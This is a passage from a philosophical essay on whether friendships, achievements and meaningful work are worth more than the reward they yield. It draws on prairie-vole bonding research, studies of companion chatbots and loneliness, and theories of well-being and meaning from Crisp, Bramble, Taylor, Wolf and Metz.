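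The test is less useful against premise 4. When the rewards are equal, a hedonist can regard her refusal as a harmless quirk, but the two sides disagree once the stranger is slightly better company. If the friendship would yield 100 units of reward and the replacement 101, premise 4 implies that she makes a mistake by keeping her friend. Most people would think worse of someone who left an old friend for a 1% gain. They would not think worse of her for leaving a friend who had made her miserable for years, so reward matters too.

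### The deception test

In his 1970 essay "Death", Thomas Nagel argued that a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back suffers a misfortune even if he never finds out. Nagel thought that discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed, so he rejected the view that what a person doesn't know can't hurt him.

Shelly Kagan gave a fuller example in "Me and My Life" (1994). A businessman dies content, believing that his family loves him, that the community respects him and that his company is doing well. In fact, his wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him so they could borrow the car, his neighbours wanted his donations, and his partner was stealing from the company. Another man might have a life that felt exactly the same but a family that really did love him. If a relationship is valuable only for the reward it gives the person in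 it, the two men's marriages were equally valuable.

Few people believe this. The test therefore bears on premise 4 in a way the replacement test doesn't, because it concerns what a relationship is worth, not whether the businessman would exchange it. It also changes less than the experience machine does, since the businessman lived in the real world among real people and, where his family was concerned, lacked only their love.

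A hedonist can say that our reaction comes from cases in which contempt eventually shows, or that we are condemning the wife and children and mistaking our condemnation for pity. Both probably explain part of the reaction. We could remove the blame by supposing that the family members are incapable of love and pretend out of kindness. Many people would still prefer not to be the businessman, though perhaps less strongly.

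Kagan himself suggested a point in the hedonist's favor, that a benefit to a person must make some difference to his body or mind. If so, the deception may have made the businessman's *life* go worse without making *him* any worse off. This is a serious argument that well-being depends only on what happens inside a person. But it does not support premise 4, which says that the marriage had no value beyond its reward, because a life that went worse for lack of love was missing something of value.

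The tests tend to agree about Aristotle's three kinds of friendship:

| Friendship | Would an equally rewarding replacement do? | Would hidden contempt matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Utility, such as with an accountant | Yes | Hardly, if the accounts are right |
| Pleasure, such as with a tennis partner | Usually | Somewhat |
| Character, such as with a lifelong friend | No | Yes, it would mean there was no such friendship |

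### How prairie voles form a bond

Pearce's suggestion that friends matter because they release the brain's own opioids raises a different doubt. If a chemical produces attachment, perhaps any source of the chemical would do. Biologists have studied the chemistry of attachment most closely in prairie voles, small North American rodents that form lasting pairs. *But What Behavior?* (Froemke, 2026) recounts that field researchers kept trapping the same prairie voles together, while they usually caught nearby montane voles alone. In the laboratory, researchers put a vole in a box with its partner at one end and a stranger at the other, and measure how long it huddles with each.

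Early experiments linked bonding to a few chemicals that act on the brain's reward system. According to the review *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, female voles given the hormone oxytocin in the brain preferred a male partner to a stranger, but not if they also received a drug that blocks oxytocin. In males, blocking the receptor for a related hormone, vasopressin, prevented both the preference for a partner and the usual attacks on strangers. *BAC-Based Sequencing of Behaviorally-Relevant Genes in the Prairie Vole* describes one type of dopamine receptor as essential for males to form a bond and another as apparently inhibiting bonding.

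In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen and colleagues (2023) used gene editing to breed voles with no working oxytocin receptor. These voles still preferred their partners to strangers. Mothers without the receptor gave birth and nursed many of their pups to weaning.

Froemke denies that this makes the receptor dispensable for bonding. He points out that only about half of the mutant mothers' litters survived, compared with nearly all of the others. In a follow-up by the same laboratory, ordinary voles showed a preference for their partner after six hours together, but mutants did not. The mutants caught up within five days. Froemke also doubts that time spent huddling measures everything a bond involves.

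Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, recorded activity in the nucleus accumbens as voles got to know each other. Females without the oxytocin receptor were less interested in an unfamiliar male, and their accumbens responded less when they first investigated him. But after several days together, this response had grown much as it does in ordinary females. Each group had only 8 to 11 animals, and the effects in males were different. Oxytocin seems to speed up bonding and shape how it starts, but a bond can apparently form without it. It would therefore be a mistake to treat oxytocin as the reward that attachment is aimed at.

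Even if a single chemical caused bonding, partners would not be interchangeable. Before a female vole bonds, almost any healthy male would do, and in these experiments the researchers choose one for her. Afterwards she huddles with him and drives other males away. Suppose we model her as a learning program that starts by giving every male a value of 2, and a week later gives her partner 8 and a stranger −3. The same learning rule and chemicals produced both values, but the stranger can't supply what the partner does, because her brain now responds differently to the two males.

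The right injection might make her bond with the stranger instead. But a happily married woman could be horrified by the offer of an injection that would make her love a different man just as much, even if she believed it would work. She wants her husband, and the injection would take away that desire without satisfying it.

Evidence from voles can't show that an animal loves an individual rather than a set of cues. If a vole recognizes its partner mainly by smell, it might accept a stranger with exactly the same smell. A woman can also care whether the man who comes home is her husband, even if she could never tell him from an impostor.

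### Companion chatbots

Software now offers something close to the replacement test. Companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika let people talk to a program that plays a friend or partner, and many people use general assistants the same way. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year.

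The evidence for these programs is strongest over short periods. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that talking to one relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. Trials lasting weeks have been less encouraging. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a study of 296 first-term university students. For two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, chatted with a program designed to be an ideal supportive friend, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Students felt less bad after talking to the program than after writing in the journal, but the program reduced their loneliness no more than the journal did. Only texting another student made them less lonely, by around nine percent, according to 404 Media. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study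 of Companion Chatbot Use*, likewise found no significant difference in loneliness between people who talked to a companion chatbot every day for three weeks and people who played word games.

Ruo-Ning Li, who led the student experiment, suspects that the chatbot conversations lacked the chance to give something back. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return empathy to a person. Aristotle similarly thought nobody could be friends with wine, because it can't return affection and people want it to keep only so that they can drink it. Li's explanation is plausible but not yet established, since the experiment didn't vary how much the students could give. The students also had plenty of people around them, and a chatbot may do more for someone who is housebound.

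Kirk and colleagues tested whether people might come to want a chatbot more as they like it less, the same separation of wanting from liking that Berridge found in rats. They adjusted the internal workings of a language model to make it warmer or colder, and each of their 2,028 participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at parting from the model rose over the same period, and faster with the warm versions. About 23% of participants came to want the model more while liking it less. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, roughly one more person showed this pattern. The warm versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health.

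The comparison with addiction has limits. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the model, and 45% of participants came to both like and want it more. Liking also tends to become calmer in good marriages while attachment deepens. Kirk and colleagues answer that people in their trial felt less understood as the weeks went by, which is unusual in a deepening friendship.

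Other studies have examined whether chatbots replace human company. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who spent more time using it were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end, after controlling for their starting levels. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, people who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with other people, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being.

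Neither study shows that the chatbots were the cause. Fang and colleagues assigned the topic and the format, but participants decided how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked for longer. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, so isolation might have led to chatbot use. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for a year and found signs of influence in both directions. Greater social use of chatbots predicted later loneliness, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but not the reverse.

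The best causal evidence that AI use displaces human contact is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The fourteen-day group saw more people in person, and their loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more than the other group's. Their mood and general well-being did not change significantly. The effect on loneliness is small, and participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers. Most of them used ChatGPT for work and information rather than company. Some said that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help, so having an easier way to get answers had reduced their contact with people.

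### A shortcut, a different good or a poor substitute

Whether a companion chatbot is a shorter route to the same reward depends on what the user wants. It often is for someone who wants to feel better this evening, because it is always available and no one has to travel. But the trials suggest that it is a poor substitute for human company if the user wants to be less lonely next month, at least for students with other students nearby.

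Some people use AI companions for something that a friend doesn't provide. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a survey of teenagers in which 18% used AI companions to practise social interaction and 12% used them for role-playing. Rehearsing a difficult conversation or talking to a fictional character is a different good from friendship, and it makes little sense to compare them.

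By Aristotle's standard, a chatbot can offer utility and pleasure but not a friendship of character, which requires each friend to wish the other well. The psychologist Nicholas Epley says in Fortune (2026) that a chatbot gives no sense of being known by another person because "there's nothing there". If he is right, a user who wants someone to care about her is in a position like that of Kagan's deceived businessman, except that she usually knows the chatbot is a program. She may have decided that imitation affection is better than none.

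Yet some users would refuse a replacement. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) notes that many people have shown distress when a company shut down a companion app or an update changed a companion's personality. These reports come from outside controlled studies, and people also get upset about losing a familiar routine. But if a user mourns one companion and doesn't want another equally soothing one, she wants that particular companion, even if it has never cared about her. She is evidence against premise 2, just as a loyal friend is.

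Under Armstrong's definition of wireheading, using a chatbot would count as wireheading if the user's goal were human company and the chatbot stopped her feeling lonely without giving her any. Current chatbots mostly don't relieve loneliness for long. A defender of premise 4 can therefore recommend human friends without giving up the premise, because friends currently yield more reward. That advice would change if a later chatbot relieved loneliness as well as a friend does and kept doing so. The defender would then have to say that a woman who replaced all her friends with the chatbot had lost nothing, provided her friends didn't miss her.

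## How theories of meaning and flourishing judge the two routes

If a woman replaces all her friends with an equally comforting chatbot, whether she has lost anything depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which philosophers call *well-being*. Most theories of well-being conflict with premise 4, the claim that a pursuit is worth only the reward it yields.

The theories are easiest to compare on a single case. Suppose the malaria biologist could have had either of two lives. In one, she does her research, marries and keeps her friends. In the other, she spends her days stimulating her brain with an electrode. Both lives would give her the same total reward, and she would feel all of it as pleasure. The case includes pleasure because hardly anyone thinks a reward signal is good for someone who doesn't feel it.

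### Four theories of well-being

*Hedonism* about well-being is the theory that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, a complete hedonist must also hold that pleasure is good because it is pleasant. Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century founder of utilitarianism, measured pleasures by their intensity and duration. By his standard, the two lives are equally good for the biologist.

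This theory is about the biologist's good and not her motives, so it doesn't need premise 2. It also doesn't establish premise 4. Crisp (2003) points out in a draft of *Hedonism Reconsidered* that someone can hold that only pleasure is good *for* a person and still believe in moral or aesthetic value. Such a hedonist could say that the biologist's research is morally better than sitting at an electrode, although it leaves her no better off.

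A *desire-satisfaction* theory holds that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Economists came to favour this approach because choices reveal preferences, whereas pleasure is hard to measure. The biologist wants to cure malaria, and the electrode would leave that desire unsatisfied, so the life of work and love is better for her.

But an electrode might also create new desires and satisfy them at once. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a free, unlimited drug that gives the user a very strong desire for more every morning. Taking it brings no pleasure, but going without is painful. If well-being were simply the sum of satisfied desires, fifty years of addiction would raise the user's well-being by satisfying more than 18,000 desires. Most desire theorists avoid this result by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to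 be an addict. Many also count only the desires a person would have if fully informed, since someone raised in a monastery may want to stay only because he knows nothing else.

Even a fully informed person could want the electrode more than anything, and according to desire theory, life with it would then be better for her. A deeper objection is that the theory gets the explanation backwards. The biologist wants to cure malaria because she thinks a cure would be good, not the other way around.

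An *objective list* theory says that several things are good for people, typically including friendship and knowledge as well as pleasure. The biologist's two lives contain equal pleasure, but only one contains the other goods on the list. Critics call such theories elitist because they imply that knowledge is good even for someone who neither wants nor enjoys it. One response is to count an item only when the person wants or enjoys it. Critics also ask who decides what belongs on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that philosophers can rely only on reflective judgement, but that the same is true of hedonists and desire theorists.

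*Perfectionism*, the theory behind Bradford's account of achievement, holds that things belong on such a list because they develop or exercise human nature. Research and marriage exercise many human capacities, while the electrode exercises hardly any. Aristotle claimed that the human good lies in reasoning well, because reasoning is what humans characteristically do. The main objection to perfectionism goes back to this claim, and it is that a person might be a fine example of a human being and still have a life that is not good for her.

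| Theory | Better life if both are equally pleasant | What would favour the electrode |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism, in Bentham's version | Neither | Slightly more pleasure |
| Desire satisfaction | Work and love, if she wants them | A stronger, informed desire for the electrode |
| Objective list | Work and love | Enough extra pleasure to outweigh the other goods |
| Perfectionism | Work and love | Very little, since using it exercises so few abilities |

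The desire theory could still supply the indirect-route argument's missing step from what people seek (premise 2) to what is worth seeking (premise 4). If the biologist ultimately wants only her own reward, the electrode gives her everything she ultimately wants, so on this theory the two lives are equally good for her. But this step works only if premise 2 is true, and the mother who wants her child to do well for its own sake is a counterexample.

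### Why the longer life might contain better pleasures

Long, dull pleasures are an old problem for hedonists. In Crisp's example, a soul waiting in heaven can choose the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will die at 77, or the life of an oyster, which feels mild pleasure like that of floating drunk in a warm bath but can live as long as the soul likes. If Haydn's life contains 1,000 units of pleasure a year and the oyster's contains one, then for a hedonist the oyster's life becomes better after 77,000 years. Many people would choose Haydn's life however long the oyster lived. A lifetime of pleasure from an electrode raises the same problem.

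Crisp answers that pleasures differ in ways that intensity and duration don't capture. A woman who has just read *Pride and Prejudice* might say that no amount of cold lemonade could make up for losing that enjoyment, because she enjoyed the wit and the characters. She can mention these qualities and remain a hedonist, as long as the reading is good for her only because she enjoys it. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *Reasons and the Good*, Crisp thinks that the warmth of sunbathing and the coolness of lemonade are different ways of being enjoyable, just as red and blue are different ways of being coloured.

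This makes Haydn's life better for people as they are. But suppose the angel also offers to change the soul's desires so that it wants the oyster's pleasures far more strongly than it has ever wanted anything. In the 2003 draft, Crisp defined a pleasure as an experience that someone wants because of how it feels, so stronger wanting meant more pleasure. He accepted that the oyster's life would then be better. On this view, an electrode that changed the biologist's desires in the same way would also give the biologist a better life.

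*A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (Bramble, 2016) defends a version of hedonism that comes closer to rejecting the electrode. Bramble starts from the idea that nothing can benefit or harm someone unless it changes how her experiences feel. He argues that if success could benefit a person without her feeling it, it could also benefit her after her death. He thinks it can't, since Vincent van Gogh's enormous fame after his death doesn't seem to make his life any less unfortunate. He concludes that success a living person never feels doesn't benefit her either.

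People who think Kagan's deceived businessman had a worse life than he realised will probably doubt that posthumous success counts for nothing. They could say that van Gogh's fame made his life go a little better, but not nearly enough to make up for his misery. Bramble admits this is possible but sees no reason why such benefits should always be small.

Bramble gives two reasons why a life of bodily pleasure would be a poor one. One is that the pleasures of love, learning and art may be much greater than they appear. They are hard to notice because they build up slowly, have no particular place in the body, and require people to pay attention to something else. He cites the philosopher Daniel Haybron's example of a whining refrigerator, which can spoil someone's morning without their realising it until the noise stops. If people can miss displeasure, they can presumably miss pleasure too.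 But the example also weakens Bramble's argument, because a career of absorbing work could contain just as much unnoticed strain.

His other reason is the claim that a pleasure adds nothing in itself to how well a life goes if it only repeats an earlier one. Suppose each press of a lever gives the biologist a pleasure of 10, and she presses it 10,000 times. Bentham would count 100,000 units of pleasure. For Bramble, if every press feels exactly the same, only the first makes her life better in itself. The others might still relax her or keep her going until something new comes along. By contrast, each friend is different, and a deepening friendship keeps producing pleasures that neither person has felt before.

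This rule would settle the matter against an electrode that always feels the same, but Bramble also applies it to pain, which is awkward. If a woman has the same headache on a hundred days, the rule implies that the last ninety-nine don't in themselves make her life worse. Bramble could reply that a hundred headaches would bring new kinds of misery, such as despair, but the ninety-ninth headache seems bad even if she doesn't despair. His rule is about whole lives, and he thinks how well someone is doing on a particular day matters only for its effect on the whole. In a later book he argued that there is no such thing as well-being at a time. Bradley, in *A Defense of Temporal Well-Being*, finds this very surprising, because people often say that a life started badly and got better.

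Bramble also doubts that anything except real love could produce the full range of love's pleasures. Family members who only pretended to love someone would keep getting small things wrong, such as when to be patient. A machine might avoid this by copying exactly the experiences someone would have had in the real world, and Bramble thinks a person would be no worse off inside it. So his hedonism favours the long route only while no device can supply pleasures as varied and deep.

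### Evolution and the value of accomplishment

The hedonist still has to explain why so many people think that a career like the biologist's is good for her apart from the pleasure. Crisp suggests an explanation from evolution. Among hunter-gatherers, those who achieved more probably received more food and more esteem, so people learned to value accomplishment. Philosophers call this a *debunking* argument, because it explains a belief in a way that is supposed to make it less credible. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

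1. People value accomplishment because valuing it paid off for their ancestors.
2. They would have come to value it for this reason whether or not it was good in itself.
3. So their conviction that it is good in itself is poor evidence that it is.

The same argument seems to apply to pleasure, as it did when hedonists tried to explain away people's refusal of the experience machine. Animals that enjoyed eating and mating, and disliked injury, left more descendants, and they would have done so whether or not pleasure was good in itself.

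Crisp recognizes this problem but thinks it affects pleasure less than accomplishment. He argues that the value of pleasure seems to depend less on other people's opinions, since some cultures have cared little about individual accomplishment, while all human beings have sought pleasure and avoided pain. This is a weak reason to exempt pleasure, because a desire that natural selection built deeply into us would be universal whether or not its object was valuable. Nearly all parents care more about their own children than about strangers' children, but few philosophers infer from this that their own children matter more.

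He also asks how human achievements would look to a god. Writing *War and Peace* is minor compared with creating a universe, but an enjoyable afternoon is still enjoyable whoever is looking. The comparison makes caring about greatness seem vain. It diminishes the biologist's work less, because a child her drug saves is still saved from a god's point of view.

Hedonists usually answer that people can tell pleasure is good just by feeling it, and this is probably still their best answer. But it is awkward for Bramble, who defends hedonism by arguing that people are often wrong about how their own experiences feel. He could say that people misjudge how much pleasure they are having, but not whether pleasure is good.

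Crisp has an argument that only pleasure is good for people, and it doesn't depend on evolution. He imagines R, who writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and has every virtue, but takes no pleasure in any of it. He doubts that her life has any value for her. Many people would hesitate too, but the example shows at most that accomplishment needs some pleasure before it benefits anyone. Crisp replies that if accomplishment can add something alongside pleasure, it should be able to add something alone. That doesn't follow, because accomplishment might add value only in combination with pleasure, just as a sail adds to a boat's speed only when there is wind.

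The debunking argument therefore doesn't separate the two values as much as a defender of premise 4 needs. Crisp claims only that hedonism is a reasonable view. Bramble doesn't rely on debunking, and mentions that the evolutionary explanations face their own challenges.

### Sisyphus and the implanted drive

People sometimes say that a comfortable life lacked meaning, or that a hard life was full of it. *Meaning* in this sense may be a way for a life to be good that is separate from well-being, so the electrode could fail to provide meaning even if it provided as much well-being as anything else.

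Taylor (1967), in *The Meaning of Life*, used the Greek myth of Sisyphus to examine what makes a life meaningful. The gods condemned Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill for ever, only for it to roll back down each time. Taylor thought this existence was meaningless because nothing came of the work, not because of the effort or pain. In his view, it would be just as meaningless if the stone were a pebble, but the work would have a point if the stones stayed at the top and became part of a beautiful and lasting temple.

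Taylor then supposed that the gods took pity on Sisyphus and put a substance in his veins that gave him an overwhelming desire to roll stones. The stone still rolls back and he builds no temple, but Sisyphus now feels as if he has entered heaven, because all he wants is to roll stones and he will do so forever.

Giving Sisyphus a drive to roll stones changes what he wants, and therefore which events raise his reward signal. An electrode would change the signal directly. Suppose that rolling a stone originally yields a reward of −5 and resting yields 0. An electrode that adds 10 whatever he does would raise these to 5 and 10, so he would feel better but still prefer to rest. The implanted drive raises the reward for rolling from −5 to 10 and leaves resting at 0, so he would now prefer to roll.

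After the gods' intervention, Sisyphus takes an indirect route to reward. He has to move a real stone, and he succeeds every time. The gods have tampered with him, but by Armstrong's definition he isn't wireheading, because he achieves the goal he now has. So anyone who thinks something is wrong with his life can't object that he has taken a shortcut.

Taylor ultimately preferred the implanted drive to the temple, because once Sisyphus had finished building, he would have nothing to do except look at the result for eternity, which Taylor called infinite boredom. He thought that human lives, seen from a distance, resemble the original myth. The cicada spends seventeen years underground so that its young can do the same, and people raise children who will raise children. The builders of a ruined civilisation might wonder what the point had been if they could see the broken pots that archaeologists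 dig up. But their work hadn't seemed pointless to them at the time, and Taylor concluded that the building itself had given their lives meaning.

On this view, the biologist's life has meaning because she is deeply interested in her work, whether or not it leads to a cure. A life spent rolling stones, gazing at sand or torturing puppies would also have meaning if the person were interested enough, which is the usual objection to Taylor. He may have taken this objection seriously himself, because elsewhere, in *The Meaning of Life (III)*, he holds that only creative lives are meaningful, and Sisyphus's is not creative.

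### Loving something worth loving

Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, agrees with Taylor that people need to care about what they do, but she thinks it must also be worth caring about. She writes that meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". People must also engage actively with what they care about, for instance by creating or protecting it.

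Wolf begins with motives that are neither selfish nor dutiful. When she stays up all night to sew the wings on her daughter's butterfly costume, she does it out of love. She doesn't think it is best for her, and it isn't a duty. People have similar motives when they work on a garden or a piece of philosophy, and Wolf thinks such motives are what make lives meaningful.

Both of Wolf's conditions are necessary. Suppose that, without knowing it, Sisyphus scares off vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby town. His work is now useful, but if he doesn't care about the town, it is hard to see how this makes his life more meaningful. The same is true of an assembly-line worker who takes no pride in a product that other people need. A woman who devotes her life to her pet goldfish does care a great deal, but Wolf doubts that a goldfish can give a life much meaning.

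Wolf considers two explanations of how Sisyphus could find stone-rolling fulfilling. Either the drug makes him see value in it that isn't there, or it has dulled his mind too much for him to notice that the work is futile. She thinks the first is more likely, because finding an activity fulfilling partly means seeing it as worthwhile. Either way, the gods have damaged him in one respect, even if he is better off overall. The same reasoning applies to an electrode that gives the biologist a sense of fulfilment while she does nothing.

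A hedonist can answer that people seek meaning because fulfilment feels good, so a false impression of meaning would do just as well if it lasted. Wolf replies that people want their lives to actually be a certain way. They tend to look at themselves from outside, and they want to see something that others could appreciate. She compares this with wanting not to be alone, a desire that merely feeling accompanied doesn't satisfy. The comparison seems right about what many people want, but Wolf's account of the need doesn't show whether they are right to want it, which is the issue in debunking arguments.

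### Who decides what is worthwhile

The most common objection to Wolf is that somebody has to decide which projects are worthy, and she admits that she has no theory of objective value and no procedure for finding out what has it. She suggests starting with the idea that useful activities are better candidates than useless ones. Her examples show how hard it is to go further. She thinks that philosophy and basketball have value independent of a person's own interest in them, but that sudoku apparently doesn't. Basketball players get more exercise and company, but it isn't obvious why the game itself should be worthier than sudoku.

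The biologist's case is different because almost everyone agrees that preventing malaria is worthwhile, including hedonists, who can say that the children she saves will have more pleasure and less pain. The value of her project then lies outside her, which is all that Wolf's condition requires. So a hedonist about well-being could accept that her life has more meaning than a life of electrode stimulation, and disagree with Wolf only about whether that meaning benefits the biologist apart from how it feels.

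In his book *Meaning in Life* (2013), the philosopher Thaddeus Metz tried to say what worthwhile projects have in common. He argued that a life gains meaning when a person uses her reason, in a broad sense, to respond well to the *fundamental* conditions of human existence, those that account for much else. In his view, Charles Darwin's life was meaningful because evolution explains so much about living things, and Nelson Mandela's because freedom makes so much else in people's lives possible. The biologist would do well by this standard, since she investigates how a major disease works and helps free people from it. Rolling a stone or pressing a lever affects nothing else. Unlike Wolf, Metz doesn't require the person to love what she does.

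Metz's theory gives a more definite answer to the question of who decides, because whether something explains or makes possible a great deal else is partly a matter of fact. But someone still has to judge that fundamental things matter most for meaning. The theory also fits scientists and statesmen better than it fits a man who spends ten years looking after his dying mother. Metz could say that the man supports her ability to live as a person, which is fundamental to everything else in her life. That may be true, but the man would probably say he did it because she was his mother.

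### What questionnaires can add

Psychologists usually study these matters by asking people about their own lives. Many measure happiness as contentment or life satisfaction, but others want a broader measure. Martin Seligman, for example, has proposed counting positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Roy Baumeister and three colleagues tried to separate happiness from meaning in a 2013 survey of about 400 American adults. People who rated their lives as happier also strongly tended to rate them as more meaningful. The researchers then held each rating constant to see what was associated with the other. Having one's needs and wants satisfied was associated with happiness but had little to do with meaning. Worry, stress and thinking about the past and future were associated with more meaning and less happiness.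 People who described themselves as givers reported more meaning, and people who described themselves as takers reported more happiness.

These results fit Wolf's remark that fulfilling projects, such as caring for a sick friend, often bring anxiety, but they are easy to overstate. The participants decided for themselves what "happy" and "meaningful" meant, and the differences appear only after the researchers remove the large overlap between the two ratings. What is left may partly reflect how people use the words. Todd Kashdan and other psychologists had already objected in 2008 that researchers were drawing too sharp a line between pleasant lives and worthwhile ones, given how much the measures overlap. Laura King and colleagues also found, in experiments published in 2006, that putting people in a better mood could make them judge their lives to be more meaningful.

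More recently, Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate have argued that some people want a *psychologically rich* life, full of varied and interesting experiences that change how they see things, more than a happy or meaningful one. In surveys across several countries, most people who had to choose picked a happy or meaningful life, but a minority picked a rich one. This view resembles Bramble's emphasis on variety, but he counts only varied pleasures as good, while a rich life can include experiences that were miserable at the time.

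A correlation between such ratings can't show whether people value meaning for itself or for the pleasure it brings. Even if the ratings matched perfectly, a hedonist would say that meaningful work is good because it pleases people, while Wolf would say that it pleases them because they see that it is good. Both would expect the same ratings. An experiment that showed which of the two causes the other wouldn't answer the question either, because people can value an activity for itself even when it has other benefits. Some people run for the sake of running, for example, although it also makes them fitter.

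Surveys of this kind could be evidence against premise 2 if they found people who knowingly chose a more meaningful life over a more pleasant one, but they could not show that those people had chosen well. As Crisp says of using happiness research in public policy, we have to decide whether anything besides happiness matters before we can know how much weight to give the results.
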